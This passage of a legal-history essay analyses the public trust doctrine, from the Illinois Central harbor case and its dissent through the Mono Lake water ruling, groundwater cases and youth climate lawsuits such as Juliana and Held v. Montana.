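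Field's comparison of the grant to a transfer of the harbor to a foreign country is weaker than it looks. He wrote that everyone would call such a transfer a gross perversion of the trust, and he believed that every objection to it applied equally to a transfer to a private company. But a company in Illinois has to obey Illinois law, whereas a foreign government might not have to. The comparison works only if owning the lakebed would have put the railroad beyond the legislature's control in some way that mattered, and the dissenters denied that it would.

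### Selling the discretion of later legislatures

Field also made an argument that depends much less on history. It drew on *Newton v. Commissioners*, a Supreme Court case about Ohio's promise in 1846 to make Canfield the permanent county seat if its people met certain conditions. They did, and the town became the county seat. In 1874 the legislature moved the seat to another town, and some citizens of Canfield sued, claiming that the state had made a contract with them. The Court ruled against them. It held that a legislature can't make an unrepealable contract about a matter of government, because each new legislature has the same power as the one before it and must be free to respond when circumstances change.

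Field thought that what was true of a county seat must be even more true of a major harbor. A harbor may need different laws later than it needs today, and he wrote that the legislature "could not give away nor sell the discretion of its successors". Suppose that by 1900 ships had grown too big for the railroad's docks. A state that owned the lakebed could move the docks or let someone build better ones, but if the railroad owned it, the state would have to persuade the railroad or buy it out.

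This argument would work even if nobody had ever described the lakebed as trust property. But every sale of public land limits what later legislatures can do to some extent. A state that sells a farm can't decide ten years later to put a hospital there without buying the farm back. Field must have thought that running a harbor is part of governing and owning a farm is not. That seems right in these two cases, but he gave no general way to distinguish them beyond observing that a harbor's needs keep changing. The same could be said of much of the land in the middle of a growing city.

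The argument from successors also supports a weaker remedy. It explains why the 1873 legislature could undo the 1869 grant, but not why a court should cancel a grant that the current legislature still wants. Field never settled whether a grant of all the land under a state's navigable waters was void or only revocable. He wrote that it would be held, "if not absolutely void on its face, as subject to revocation". Illinois had already revoked this grant, so the outcome was the same either way. But the difference matters to a citizen who wants a judge to stop a sale that the legislature has just approved.

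### What the dissenters thought Illinois had kept

Justice George Shiras wrote the dissent, which Horace Gray and Henry Brown joined. He began by citing precedent. The Supreme Court had more than once described land under tidal water as the absolute property of the state, which could grant it to anyone it chose, and New Jersey's highest court had upheld such a grant to a railroad in the *Stevens* case. Illinois itself seemed to assume it could sell the lakebed, since it said in its complaint that the railroad's claim was preventing an "advantageous sale or other disposition" of it.

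Shiras also couldn't see how the size of a grant could decide whether it was valid. The majority accepted that Illinois could give away a parcel for a pier. If the state could give away one acre, he thought, the legislature should decide whether to give away a thousand, because it could weigh the effect on the public better than a court could. He added that a thousand acres was a small part of the state's share of Lake Michigan, and that a railroad the size of the Illinois Central needed a lot of room for its terminals.

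Most importantly, Shiras denied that the public had lost anything yet. The act forbade the company to obstruct the harbor or impair navigation, and the legislature could still control dock charges. The company would have to obey every law that bound other landowners. If it tried to sell the lakebed or stopped paying the state its percentage, Illinois could take it to court and perhaps get the land back as a penalty. Shiras did not dispute the majority's account of public rights in navigable water, but he thought those rights should be enforced only if the railroad tried to violate them.

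Field had a good answer to part of this. Illinois kept the power to prevent particular abuses, but it could not decide where docks should go or make the railroad build one. The railroad could delay improving the harbor indefinitely, or lease the waterfront to other businesses on any terms it chose. The public could have used the harbor, like the swimmers on the hotel's beach, but would have had no say in what became of it.

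Shiras also argued that if Illinois came to regret the bargain, it could condemn the company's rights, that is, take them by law and pay what they were worth. The state therefore had not lost control of the harbor for good. Field did not really answer this point. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Shiras would have left the company's title open to a forced purchase under a liability rule. Field let the state take back the lakebed without paying for it, though he accepted that it ought to pay for some improvements.

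The disagreement is therefore partly about who should bear the cost of a legislature's mistake. Shiras's rule puts the cost on later taxpayers, many of whom had no vote when the legislature made the bargain, while Field's rule puts it on the company that accepted the grant. Field's rule seems fairer when the grant is as lopsided as this one. But it also means that a company that doubts it can keep a large grant will offer less for it, or build less on it, even when the deal is good for the public.

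### Harlan's revocable license

Harlan had reached the same result in 1888 on narrower grounds. He read the act as a license to build a harbor on the state's behalf, and whoever grants a license can normally withdraw it. The railroad had paid nothing for its new powers, had no deadline for building anything, and would owe the state a percentage only once the docks earned money. The repeal withdrew those powers and cancelled any debt that might have come with them, which returned the company to its position under its original charter.

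The act is difficult to read as a temporary permission, because it granted the lakebed "in fee" and provided that the company would hold it "in perpetuity". The company had also relied on the grant, spending about $230,000 on the lakefront between 1869 and 1873. Harlan's second reason was that *Fletcher* protected only later good-faith buyers, not the company that first received the land. Kearney and Merrill find neither reason entirely persuasive. They argue that even a narrow reading of *Fletcher* would require some ground for cancelling the original grant, such as fraud, and Illinois never tried to prove fraud in court.

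Field described the license theory at some length and agreed that a license would be revocable, but he didn't say that the act had created one. Kearney and Merrill speculate that he included the passage to secure Harlan's vote. If the majority had relied only on the license theory, *Illinois Central* would be a case about the wording of one statute, and the public trust doctrine would need a different leading case.

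### Greed, public benefit and probable bribery

Kearney and Merrill checked the usual story of the harbor grant against newspapers, legislative records and the railroad's own letters. They found it wrong about the public benefit, misleading about the motive and probably right about the bribery. In that story, a greedy railroad corrupted the legislature, or at least fooled it, and obtained a priceless harbor until the Supreme Court stepped in. Sax told a version of it in 1970 and saw little public benefit in the grant. Richard Epstein, who is far more sympathetic to private property, thought the public had probably been underpaid.

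The letters suggest that the company feared losing what it had at least as much as it wanted more. Its depot and tracks stood on land made from the lake, under permissions from a city that might not have owned the lakebed. If somebody else got the water to the east, the company's works could be cut off from the lake. William Osborn, the chairman, told European investors in June 1869 that the company had been determined to keep anyone else from taking possession of the lake outside its own grounds. Kearney and Merrill conclude that fear was the main motive and profit a secondary one. This may be a little generous, because Osborn wrote the June letter after hostile newspaper reports had unsettled the shareholders, when he had good reason to sound cautious. In April, just after the act passed, he had told investors that the project would be "very remunerative" and was probably the company's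 most important step since its founding.

The evidence of a public purpose is better. Nobody in 1869 expected the state to pay for a harbor, so the choice was between having the city or the railroad arrange for private investors to build it. Chicago's bill offered the rest of Illinois no direct payment, while the railroad's bill offered the state treasury a percentage forever. House members from outside northeastern Illinois voted 47 to 23 for the railroad's bill, and those from Cook County, which contains Chicago, voted 5 to 2 against it. One supporter told the House that Illinois should not stand still "because Mr. Scammon wants to catch a breeze from Lake Michigan". Scammon was a rich opponent of the bill whose house faced the lake.

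The benefit was far from guaranteed. Palmer complained in his veto message that the bill did not oblige the railroad to build anything, and he had heard that the depot site was worth $2.6 million, more than three times the price in the bill. He wanted better terms but did not doubt that the state could sell the lakebed.

The evidence of bribery is circumstantial but extensive. In January 1869 John Douglas, the company's president, wrote to Osborn that he would accept success "at almost any reasonable expense". In February he wrote that it was most important to keep the steps taken to secure the bill "within our own knowledge". Both houses voted to investigate corruption that session, but the investigation seems never to have happened. When a representative proposed another inquiry in 1873, the railroad fought it. A former legislator claimed that year that votes had sold for anything from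 $25 to $20,000, but he had opposed the railroad in 1869, and Scammon owned the newspaper that printed the claim.

Some of the voting figures are evidence against corruption. Outside the Chicago area, House members whose districts had an Illinois Central line split almost evenly, 15 to 14, while those without one favored the bill 32 to 9. If the company was buying votes, it would probably have done better where it already knew people. Kearney and Merrill still conclude that corruption was more likely than not, though probably not the main reason the bill passed.

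They call the standard story a fable because it can justify the doctrine only to people who already believe in it for other reasons. That criticism is fair, but Field's arguments don't depend on the story. He mentioned that the bill's passage had drawn criticism, then decided the case on other grounds. If he was right, even an honest legislature would have lacked the power to give up the harbor.

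The history more seriously undermines Field's claim that the grant took in practically the whole harbor. The grant began at the south pier of the Chicago River, so it left out the river, where anyone with land on the bank could build a dock. The railroad's harbor would have added to a working port and had to compete with it. Under Field's test, the grant was bad only if it substantially impaired the public's interest in the water that remained. With the river still open to ships, that was a closer question than he made it seem. Field was deeply suspicious of monopolies and may have been too quick to see one here.

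Kearney and Merrill also object that Field gave later judges no principle for distinguishing grants that improve public access from those that reduce it. They would prefer that an agency decide case by case, as the War Department did in 1872 when it approved a line in the water and let the railroad build behind it. That would require more confidence in public officials than Field's rule does. An agency can also be lobbied, much as Field feared the legislature had been.

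### Leases and sales on the lakefront

The ban on sale was never as strict in Illinois as Field's language suggests. Kearney and Merrill recount on The Volokh Conspiracy that the 1896 decision naming the legislature as trustee also let it give submerged land to a park district, on the understanding that the district would sell some of it to pay for a stretch of Lake Shore Drive. Wescoat, in *Submerged Landscapes*, cites a 1966 case about the legislature's later decision to sell 194.6 acres of lakebed to U.S. Steel for $19,460, or $100 an acre. The state supreme court overruled that case four years later.

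Two more recent disputes show how the rule has changed. In *Lake Michigan Federation v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1990), a federal court struck down a transfer of lakebed to Loyola University, a nonprofit that wanted to extend its grounds into the lake. The transfer came with conditions meant to preserve and even improve the public's access to the water. In 2003 the Illinois Supreme Court let the Chicago Park District rebuild Soldier Field, a stadium on trust land, to the specifications of the Chicago Bears. The football team got a long lease and control over public access to the building. The court allowed this mainly because the park district kept the title.

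These results seem backward if the aim is to let people use the lakefront. The university would have let the public onto the land it owned, while the team can keep people out even though it doesn't own the land. Kearney and Merrill call the distinction between selling land and leasing it long-term "rather mindless (but easily administered)".

The act of 1869 forbade the railroad to sell the lakebed, but Justice Field thought this restriction was "of little consequence" because the company could lease the land for any period and renew the lease whenever it liked. By the same reasoning, a public body that keeps title to land but leases it for long enough may have given up most of its control.

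A better defense of the distinction than its ease of application is that a lease ends, and the public body can then refuse to renew it or ask for different terms. Officials at that point regain the discretion that Field said no legislature could sell. But if this is the reason for allowing leases, courts should consider how long they last and what the landlord can do in the meantime. A ten-year lease protects later officials fairly well, but a lease that outlives everyone who signed it does not.

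The plan to put the Obama Presidential Center in Jackson Park, on the lakefront about seven miles south of downtown, raised the question of how far from the water the trust extends. A federal trial judge, John Robert Blakey, thought courts should review a project differently depending on whether it would fill in more of the lake, change the use of land that had already been filled, or use public land that had never been under water. He found that the center's site had never been under the lake, and he rejected the challenge. The appeals court vacated his ruling for lack of jurisdiction because the plaintiffs had sued as taxpayers, which Illinois allows, without showing the personal injury that federal courts require. His three-part scheme is therefore an interesting suggestion without the force of precedent.

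Most of downtown Chicago's lakefront is now open parkland, but the public trust doctrine is only partly responsible. A map from 1839 marked some of the land there as "Public ground forever to remain vacant of buildings". Montgomery Ward, the mail-order merchant, owned property on Michigan Avenue, and around 1900 he repeatedly persuaded Illinois courts to enforce those words. Justice Field did not object to building on the lakefront, and he expected Chicago to need more wharves and warehouses. His opinion would have let the state line the whole harbor with them, as long as ships could still get through and the public stayed in control.

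## Mono Lake and the turn to environmental protection

Justice Field cared about shipping, and nothing in his opinion would have stopped Illinois from covering the lakeshore with docks. Joseph Sax, who taught law at the University of Michigan, saw environmental uses for the case. Blumm and Schwartz (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax*, note that his 1970 article proposed the same protections for disputes over air pollution, pesticides, strip mining and the filling of wetlands.

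Sax worried more about how governments ordinarily make decisions than about corruption. A company that wants to build on a marsh has a plan, a budget and lawyers, and it will send someone to every hearing. Hundreds of thousands of people might miss the marsh, but each would lose only a little, and few will hear of the plan in time. Sax described this as a contest between "diffuse public interests" and "tightly organized groups with clear and immediate goals". An agency that deals with the same companies year after year may adopt their views, and a legislature can pass a bill without most of its members noticing its effect on one marsh.

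One of his main examples came from Massachusetts, where a state agency planned to lease about half of a 9,000-acre public park on Mount Greylock for a ski resort. Five citizens sued, and in *Gould v. Greylock Reservation Commission* (1966) the state's highest court struck down the lease because no statute plainly allowed anyone to turn the park over to a commercial venture. The court did not decide whether a ski resort was a good idea. The legislature could still authorize one by statute, which would give opponents a chance to fight the bill.

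The three restrictions that India's Supreme Court listed, on access, sale and use, come from Sax's article. The restriction on use, which requires that trust property remain fit for particular kinds of use, offered the most to conservationists. Sax suggested that it might allow a marina on San Francisco Bay but not a housing project on land made by filling the bay. He did not think that courts had treated any of the three as absolute. He found a rule of suspicion in *Illinois Central*. When a government takes something that everyone can use freely and restricts it to fewer people, or makes it serve private interests, judges should look hard at how that happened.

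If courts objected to a decision, Sax usually wanted them to send it back to a more representative body. Judges have no special ability to weigh a ski run against a forest and aren't elected to do so, but they can tell whether a small agency has made a choice that belonged to the legislature, or whether a town has disposed of a lake that matters to the whole state. Sax found that Wisconsin's courts were already asking whether towns had done this.

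Sax's test protects less than Field's rule does. A legislature that votes openly to give away a park, in view of the people who would lose by it, meets most of the test's requirements. Even the Chicago grant might have survived under that test alone, since both houses publicly overrode the governor's veto.

In *Marks v. Whitney* (1971), the California Supreme Court made the doctrine more useful to conservationists by holding that the public uses of tidelands include leaving them in their natural state as habitat, open space and places for scientific study.

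### The streams above Mono Lake

The leading environmental case is the California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), which concerned Mono Lake, a salt lake near Yosemite. The lake has no outlet, so water leaves it by evaporating or seeping away, and the salt stays behind. No fish live there, but enormous numbers of brine shrimp feed nesting gulls and migrating birds. Most of the lake's water historically came from five mountain streams.

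In 1940 Los Angeles asked the state's water board for permission to take almost the entire flow of four streams that feed Mono Lake. Local people objected that the lake's water level would fall. The board agreed that this was unfortunate, but a 1921 statute called household supply the highest use of water, and the board concluded that it had "no alternative" but to dismiss the protests.

Between 1940 and 1970 the city took an average of about 57,000 acre-feet a year, an acre-foot being enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. It then opened a second aqueduct and took nearly 100,000 a year for the next decade. By October 1979 the lake's surface was 6,373 feet above sea level, 43 feet lower than before the diversions, and its area had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. One of the two main islands had become a peninsula, and coyotes could walk to the gulls' nests. In 1981, 95 percent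 of the chicks died before they matured. The city blamed the loss of the gulls on heat and human activity, among other things. But it forecast that the lake would drop another 43 feet over 80 to 100 years before it stabilized. The conservationists feared that the lake would eventually dry up.

According to *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a Berkeley student named Tim Such was the first to suggest using the doctrine in court, after coming across Sax's article. The National Audubon Society and the Mono Lake Committee, a conservation group formed to save the lake, sued Los Angeles in 1979.

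### First in time, first in right

California water law had developed separately, out of rules gold miners made for themselves. Under the rule of appropriation, whoever first took water from a stream and put it to use could keep taking it, and latecomers got what was left. The right covered only the use of the water, since the water itself belonged to the people of the state. By 1940 anyone who wanted a new right of this kind needed a permit from the board, but earlier users still had priority, and farms and cities across the state depended on the system.

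Each side in the Mono Lake case asked for a rule that would have mostly displaced the other's. The conservationists argued that the trust was older than every appropriation and limited all of them. That would have made most water rights in California unlawful, because piping a stream to a distant farm does not help boats or fish in the stream. The city replied that the permit system had absorbed the trust, and that a license gave it the water forever, whatever happened to the lake. A trial court agreed with the city.

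The lake was navigable but the four streams were not, so the court also had to decide whether the trust covered diversions from them. Justice Allen Broussard, who wrote the court's opinion, relied on an 1884 case about miners who used water cannon to wash hillsides into the American River. The debris raised the riverbed and impaired navigation far downstream, and the court stopped the dumping even though doing so might end gold mining in the state. Broussard saw no difference in principle between obstructing a navigable river from upstream and draining a navigable lake from upstream. The trust therefore applied to Los Angeles's diversions from the streams, at least when they harmed the lake.

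On the main question, the court rejected both sides' positions. It held that the state keeps control over its navigable waters, so nobody can acquire a vested right to take water in a way that harms the uses the trust protects. This defeated the city's claim to a permanent right to the water. But the state may permit a harmful diversion, because California could not support its population without moving vast amounts of water away from the streams where it starts. Before permitting one, the state must consider its effect on trust uses and protect those uses "whenever feasible". It must also keep supervising the diversion, and it can reconsider its decision when knowledge or needs change.

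This power to reconsider covers even decisions that officials made carefully. The case for reconsideration was much stronger at Mono Lake, because no public body had ever compared the water's value to Los Angeles with its value to the lake.

The court did not define "feasible," and the definition matters because Los Angeles could nearly always get water from somewhere else if it paid enough. It left the water board or a trial judge to decide how much the city should pay, and declined to dictate any particular division of the water. This resembles Sax's own method, except that the water board is appointed, so the decision did not go back to elected officials.

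### A right that the state can reopen

*National Audubon* lets a state grant rights to water even when the grant would fail the rule from Chicago's harbor. Under that rule, a state may part with trust land only if the grant helps the public use the water or leaves the public's interest in the rest substantially unharmed. The 1940 permit would have failed on both counts, because household water for a distant city did nothing for the lake, and the lake was shrinking badly. The court said that the Chicago rule could not apply to flowing water without modification. It left the permit in force, but Los Angeles lost any assurance of keeping the water.

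The Mono Lake ruling keeps Field's argument that a legislature cannot sell the discretion of its successors, but drops his conclusion that some grants are beyond its power. *The Mono Lake Decision* (Dunning, 1983) presents the ruling as a logical extension of the trust in land law. The land cases do support the ruling's denial of a vested right against the trust. In 1913 and again in 1980, the same court had held that people who bought tidelands from the state generally owned them subject to the public's rights, and that the state owed them nothing for enforcing those rights. The state's power to permit harm to trust uses is harder to derive from those cases. Broussard himself wrote that California could not free tidelands from the trust just because the sale would serve some other public purpose, such as raising revenue. Under the Mono Lake ruling, however, the state can allow stream water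 to be diverted for use hundreds of miles away, even at the expense of trust uses, if it considers the damage first.

Part of the reason is that the Illinois Central was a private company, while Los Angeles was a city supplying its residents. The Mono Lake dispute was therefore about which members of the public should have the water, and a ban on private ownership can't settle that. California's attorney general suggested counting every public use as a trust use, which would have let the state choose freely between preserving the lake and supplying the city. The court refused, because a trust that allowed any public use would not limit the state.

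A duty to consider restrains the state less than a ban does when a grant is made, but it lasts longer. A board that studies a lake, decides in good faith that saving it would cost too much and approves the diversion has probably done what the law requires. A buyer of trust land who comes within one of Field's exceptions may keep the land for good, but the state may at any time require someone who takes water from a stream to give some of it up.

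### The lake since 1994

It took another eleven years to turn the ruling into a numerical requirement. In 1989 a trial judge temporarily barred Los Angeles from diverting water while the lake stood below 6,377 feet. The State Water Board then commissioned an environmental report, which ran to more than 1,700 pages according to the Mono Lake Committee's *Decision 1631*, and took evidence at a 43-day hearing. The board also found that the city could reasonably get water elsewhere, a finding that the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power quotes in its *Mono Basin Update* (2026).

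In September 1994 the State Water Board amended the city's licenses to require minimum flows in the streams and limit exports. The board also set a long-term target level of 6,392 feet, which it expected the lake to reach by 2014. The target was a compromise, roughly 25 feet below the level before the diversions began.

The limit on exports depends on the lake's level each April 1. If the level is from 6,380 up to 6,391 feet, Los Angeles may take 16,000 acre-feet in the following year. In 2022 the lake was about an inch below 6,380 feet, which cut the city's allowance to 4,500 acre-feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As drought hammers Mono Lake, thirsty Los Angeles must look elsewhere* (2022). Even 16,000 acre-feet is small by historical standards. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power says it has reduced its deliveries from the basin by 85 percent since 1994.

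On April 1, 2026, the lake stood at 6,382.75 feet, 9.25 feet short of the target, according to the Mono Lake Committee's *April 1 Mono Lake level*. The city could therefore take the full 16,000 acre-feet, and it planned to do so. That amount equals about a third of a foot of lake level, according to the committee's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026).

People disagree about why the recovery stalled. Climate scientists at UCLA, who built a model at the request of state officials, found that the lake would be about 4 feet higher without the city's exports, while climate change accounted for about 2.6 feet, Ian James of the Los Angeles Times reported in March 2026. LADWP replied that the model was unreliable and had not been independently peer reviewed, and argued in a letter that month that hydrology affects the lake's level more than exports do. According to the California Policy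 Center's *The Economics of Managing Mono Lake*, which opposes tighter limits, the lake reaches its target in 22 to 26 years in the city's model, and Negit Island, where many of the gulls nested, is now safe from predators.

The evidence partly supports both sides. The UCLA figures indicate that exports were the larger of the two causes, but they also imply that the lake would still be about 5 feet short if Los Angeles had taken no water. The lake is also 10 feet higher than at its low point in the early 1980s, and it probably would not be if the city had kept the water it claimed in court.

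Continuing supervision lets the state revisit an old right at any time, but the board has been slow to do so since 1994. The order had called for a new hearing if the lake was still well short of its target in September 2014. In March 2026, more than eleven years later, board members agreed that they needed a formal hearing on the diversions that year, according to the Mono Lake Committee's *State Water Board's March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026). The State Water Board's *Revised Notice of Public Workshops Regarding New Mono Lake Information* scheduled informal workshops where the board would gather evidence but make no decisions. Hindustan Times' *In 1994, California ordered Los Angeles to curb its Mono Lake diversions* (2026) reported that the lake was still below its target in October.

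### Water under the ground

Draining groundwater can also reduce the flow of streams it feeds. Early in the twentieth century, a sugar company on the Hawaiian island of Oahu dug tunnels through the mountains to bring water from the wet side to its fields on the dry side. The tunnels drained groundwater that had fed streams on the wet side. When the plantation closed in the 1990s, taro farmers and conservationists wanted the streams restored, while landowners and developers on the dry side wanted to keep receiving the water.

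In the *Waiahole Ditch* case (2000), Hawaii's supreme court held that the trust covered groundwater as well as streams. The state constitution already placed water resources in trust, and the court saw no good reason to treat water differently because it was underground. The court also went further than California had by requiring private commercial users to justify their claims to the water, and it sent the allocation back to the state commission for more work. Blumm and Schwartz count the case among the main developments since Sax.

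A California appeals court took a narrower approach in *Environmental Law Foundation v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2018), a dispute about farm wells near the Scott River in the far north of the state. The river is navigable, and pumping from nearby wells can lower it. The court held that the county had to consider the effect on the river before issuing permits for such wells. It did not make the groundwater itself trust property, so a well that takes nothing from a navigable river or lake remains outside the rule. In Hawaii, that well would be subject to the trust. California's rule follows directly from Mono Lake, where the water was taken from four streams rather than from wells.

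### Old titles, judges and newer statutes

Huffman, who also doubts the doctrine's Roman origins, thinks most courts have rejected Sax's invitation to expand it. Citation counts partly support his view. Blumm and Schwartz found that 47 court decisions and 1,184 academic articles had cited Sax's article by the end of 2020. But some of those decisions, including *National Audubon*, matter much more than the typical one.

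His deeper objection is that nobody can be sure what they own if a court can discover a public right in land or water that people have held for generations. This was a serious problem in the 1980 tidelands case, because the buyers' deeds went back to an 1870 statute and some owners had good reason to think their titles were complete. The court limited the harm by exempting land that owners had already filled. At Mono Lake, the city had spent decades building reservoirs, a tunnel and power plants around water it thought it owned the right to use. The court said that the board had to take the city's reliance into account, but that reliance alone could not prevent a new decision.

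Still, water is a weak example for Huffman. Since 1928, California's constitution has limited every water right to reasonable use, and what counts as reasonable can change in a drought or as a city grows. Anyone who took water from a California stream already held a less secure right than a homeowner. The objection is stronger for land, especially for people who bought before the courts announced the rule, since later buyers can at least pay less for a doubtful title.

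The complaint that judges are displacing legislatures also has some force at Mono Lake. *Democracy, Distrust, and the Public Trust* argues that judicial policymaking is especially inappropriate in this field. In 1979 a joint state and federal study recommended holding the lake at 6,388 feet and limiting exports to 15,000 acre-feet a year. A bill to do this failed in the legislature. Fifteen years later, after a lawsuit, appointed officials set a target 4 feet higher than the bill's and almost the same export limit.

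Still, a legislature that fails to pass a bill has not voted to let a lake shrink. The court accepted that the legislature could grant the water to Los Angeles, even at the lake's expense, as long as it considered the damage. No legislature had done so. The ruling left the city's rights in force, and the conservationists still had to seek a new decision. But the 1940 permit could no longer stop the water board or a court from weighing the lake against the city's needs, which is close to what Sax wanted from judges.

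Richard Lazarus, one of the federal government's lawyers in *National Audubon*, made a different objection in *Changing Conceptions of Property and Sovereignty in Natural Resources* (1986). Though he did not oppose protecting lakes, he thought that modern environmental statutes and the government's ordinary power to regulate now served the purposes for which courts had once needed the trust. He also thought that continuing to talk about ancient public property distracted lawyers from developing better environmental law.

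The public trust doctrine was only one of the legal reasons Los Angeles had to leave more water in the streams that feed Mono Lake. A 1955 law required the state water board to weigh fish, wildlife and recreation when it considered applications for water rights, and a 1969 law required it to consider how much water a stream needed to keep. Conservationists also won separate lawsuits under the state's fish and game code before the board issued its 1994 order.

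But the laws of 1955 and 1969 had not helped Mono Lake by themselves. In 1974, with both in force, the water board issued Los Angeles two permanent licenses for up to 167,000 acre-feet a year, far more than the streams carried on average. It held no hearing because it regarded the licenses as a formality following from the 1940 permits.

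## Climate, fisheries and beaches: who can enforce the duty

The Mono Lake licenses returned to the water board because private groups sued. California courts made that fairly easy by letting any member of the public claim that the state is harming trust property. Other courts are stricter about standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Even a plaintiff with standing may ask for something that judges think they have no power to order.

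### The atmosphere as trust property

Mary Christina Wood, a law professor at the University of Oregon, developed the theory of atmospheric trust litigation. She reasons from the Chicago case that if a state holds a harbor in trust because the whole public depends on it, it should hold the atmosphere in trust too, because people depend on it even more. A trustee must protect the property from serious damage, and climate scientists can estimate how fast emissions have to fall to prevent it. Wood argues that a court should therefore order the government to account for its emissions, much as a private trustee must, and to produce a plan for cutting them at the required rate. Officials would choose the methods, and the judge would check whether the cuts happened.

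The theory is harder for a court to enforce than the duty in the Mono Lake case, where limiting one city's diversions could raise the lake's level. No American state controls more than a small part of the world's emissions. Wood argues that governments are co-trustees of a single atmosphere, each responsible for its own share. This division is reasonable, but a judge in Oregon can't compel other governments to meet their responsibilities.

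In 2011 Our Children's Trust, an Oregon nonprofit, organized lawsuits or petitions on behalf of young people in every state. Most failed. In *Chernaik v. Brown* (2020), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the state's doctrine covered navigable waters and the land beneath them but not the atmosphere, and it declined to impose the duties of a private trustee on the state.

### State law or federal law

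The group's federal case, *Alec L. v. McCarthy*, failed for a different reason. The young plaintiffs relied on the public trust doctrine alone, and a federal court could hear their claim only if it arose under federal law. A trial court in Washington, DC, dismissed the case in 2012, and an appeals court affirmed in 2014. Both courts relied on a passage in Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for the US Supreme Court in *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012).

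In that case, Montana wanted about $41 million in rent from a power company for the riverbeds under the company's dams, and the Court had to decide how to tell whether the state owned them. Under the equal footing doctrine, a new state gets the beds of its navigable rivers on the same terms as the original thirteen, and federal law determines which rivers count as navigable. Kennedy contrasted this with the public trust doctrine, which he wrote "remains a matter of state law". The Court did not need that remark to decide who owned the riverbeds.

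Blumm and Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, argue that the courts in *Alec L.* read too much into Justice Kennedy's opinion. Kennedy wrote that states decide the scope of the trust over waters within their borders, but he did not deny that the federal government has a trust of its own. He also described the Chicago decision as a statement of Illinois law, though Justice Field had cited no Illinois law that imposed the trust. Blumm and Schaffer conclude that Field must have been applying federal law, probably the idea behind the Tenth Amendment that the people keep some powers no government may give away. They add that most state courts have treated the Chicago decision as binding federal law. Their article grew out of a brief in which 53 law professors urged the Supreme Court to hear *Alec L.*, but the Court declined.

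They are right that Kennedy's remark did not settle whether a federal trust exists, but their argument that one exists is weaker. In 1892 federal judges often applied a general common law that they did not attribute to any one government, a practice the Supreme Court abandoned in 1938. Field's failure to cite Illinois law is therefore poor evidence that he was applying the Constitution. The Tenth Amendment is also an odd source for a limit on Illinois, because its main purpose is to limit the federal government.

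Blumm and Schaffer also point out that before statehood, the United States held the beds of navigable waters for the benefit of future states. But in the passage they quote, Kennedy treats this as a presumption that Congress could overcome by making its intention plain. That looks more like a rule for reading land grants than a duty that citizens can enforce today.

The question matters because if the trust exists only in state law, nobody can use it to challenge a federal oil lease or a federal pollution standard. The trial court in *Alec L.* gave a second reason for dismissing the case, which would have applied even if the trust were federal: Congress had already put the Environmental Protection Agency in charge of greenhouse gases through the Clean Air Act. Blumm and Schaffer reject this too, arguing that a statute can replace judge-made nuisance rules but can't remove a limit on the legislature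 itself. That follows if the trust is constitutional, but they have trouble proving that it is.

### Juliana v. United States

The next federal suit added a constitutional claim to the public trust claim. In August 2015, 21 young people, an environmental group and the climate scientist James Hansen, who represented future generations, sued the federal government in Oregon. They claimed that it had violated the public trust and their constitutional right to life and liberty by promoting fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger.

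Judge Ann Aiken let the case go ahead in 2016. She held that the federal government has trust duties and that *PPL Montana* concerned only the states. She left open whether the atmosphere is trust property, because the plaintiffs had also complained of damage to federally controlled waters off the coast. A trial was due to begin in October 2018, but the government's appeals prevented it.

In January 2020 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the case must be dismissed. Writing for the majority, Judge Andrew Hurwitz accepted that climate change was injuring at least some of the plaintiffs and that they had enough evidence to go to trial on whether federal policy contributed to those injuries. They lost on the third part of the federal test for standing, which requires that a court be able to remedy the injury.

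Hurwitz gave two reasons. First, the plaintiffs' own experts thought that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not stop climate change by itself, and that a real solution would require transforming the energy system of the United States and perhaps of the industrialized world. The majority therefore doubted that a court order could achieve enough, but did not rest its decision on that. The main reason was that the plaintiffs wanted the government to prepare a plan to phase out emissions and draw down carbon dioxide, and a judge would have to decide whether the plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades. Hurwitz found no legal standard for those decisions, which involve trade-offs among energy, jobs and defense that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president.

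Judge Josephine Staton dissented, arguing that slowing the damage would be a remedy even without stopping it. She compared the government's position to shutting down the country's only defenses as an asteroid approached. She also pointed out that courts had supervised school desegregation for decades without knowing at the start exactly what it would require.

Staton's argument about partial remedies is the stronger one. A court that orders a factory to stop polluting a river doesn't first ask whether other factories will stop. Her comparison with schools is less convincing. A judge can tell whether a district still assigns children to schools by race, but the same judge might find a national emissions plan too slow while a legislature worried about heating bills finds it too fast. The trust doctrine provides no standard for choosing between those views.

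The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. Aiken allowed the change in 2023, but in May 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case because it had already held that a declaration would not remedy the injury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025, almost ten years after the plaintiffs sued. No appeals court had decided whether the federal government holds anything in trust for them.

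### Rights that voters wrote down

Young people did better in Montana, where the constitution has guaranteed a "clean and healthful environment" since 1972. In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen of them challenged a statute that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as mines and power plants. They won at trial in 2023. In December 2024 the state's supreme court agreed, by six votes to one, that the constitutional right includes a stable climate, and struck down the statute.

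Montana argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The court answered that the plaintiffs had to show only that the state was violating their right, not that a ruling would stop climate change. Under the state's argument, every polluter could defend itself by pointing to all the others. The remedy was also familiar, since judges regularly strike down statutes. The plaintiffs had originally asked for an accounting of emissions and a court-supervised plan to cut them, but the trial judge rejected those requests in 2021 on grounds much like those in *Juliana*. The plaintiffs won the right to have agencies consider emissions, which resembles what the conservationists won at Mono Lake.

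Hawaii went further because its government agreed to. Thirteen young people sued the state's transportation department under Hawaii's constitution, which places natural resources in trust and guarantees a healthful environment. They settled the case, *Navahine v. Hawaii Department of Transportation*, in June 2024, days before trial. The department promised a plan to eliminate emissions from ground, sea and interisland air transport by 2045, and at least $40 million for electric vehicle charging by 2030. A court can enforce the agreement until 2045, which makes it close to the order that the federal judges in *Juliana* thought they could not make. The objection that courts are taking over policy is much weaker when a judge enforces terms the government has accepted, but plaintiffs can't count on the government being willing to settle.

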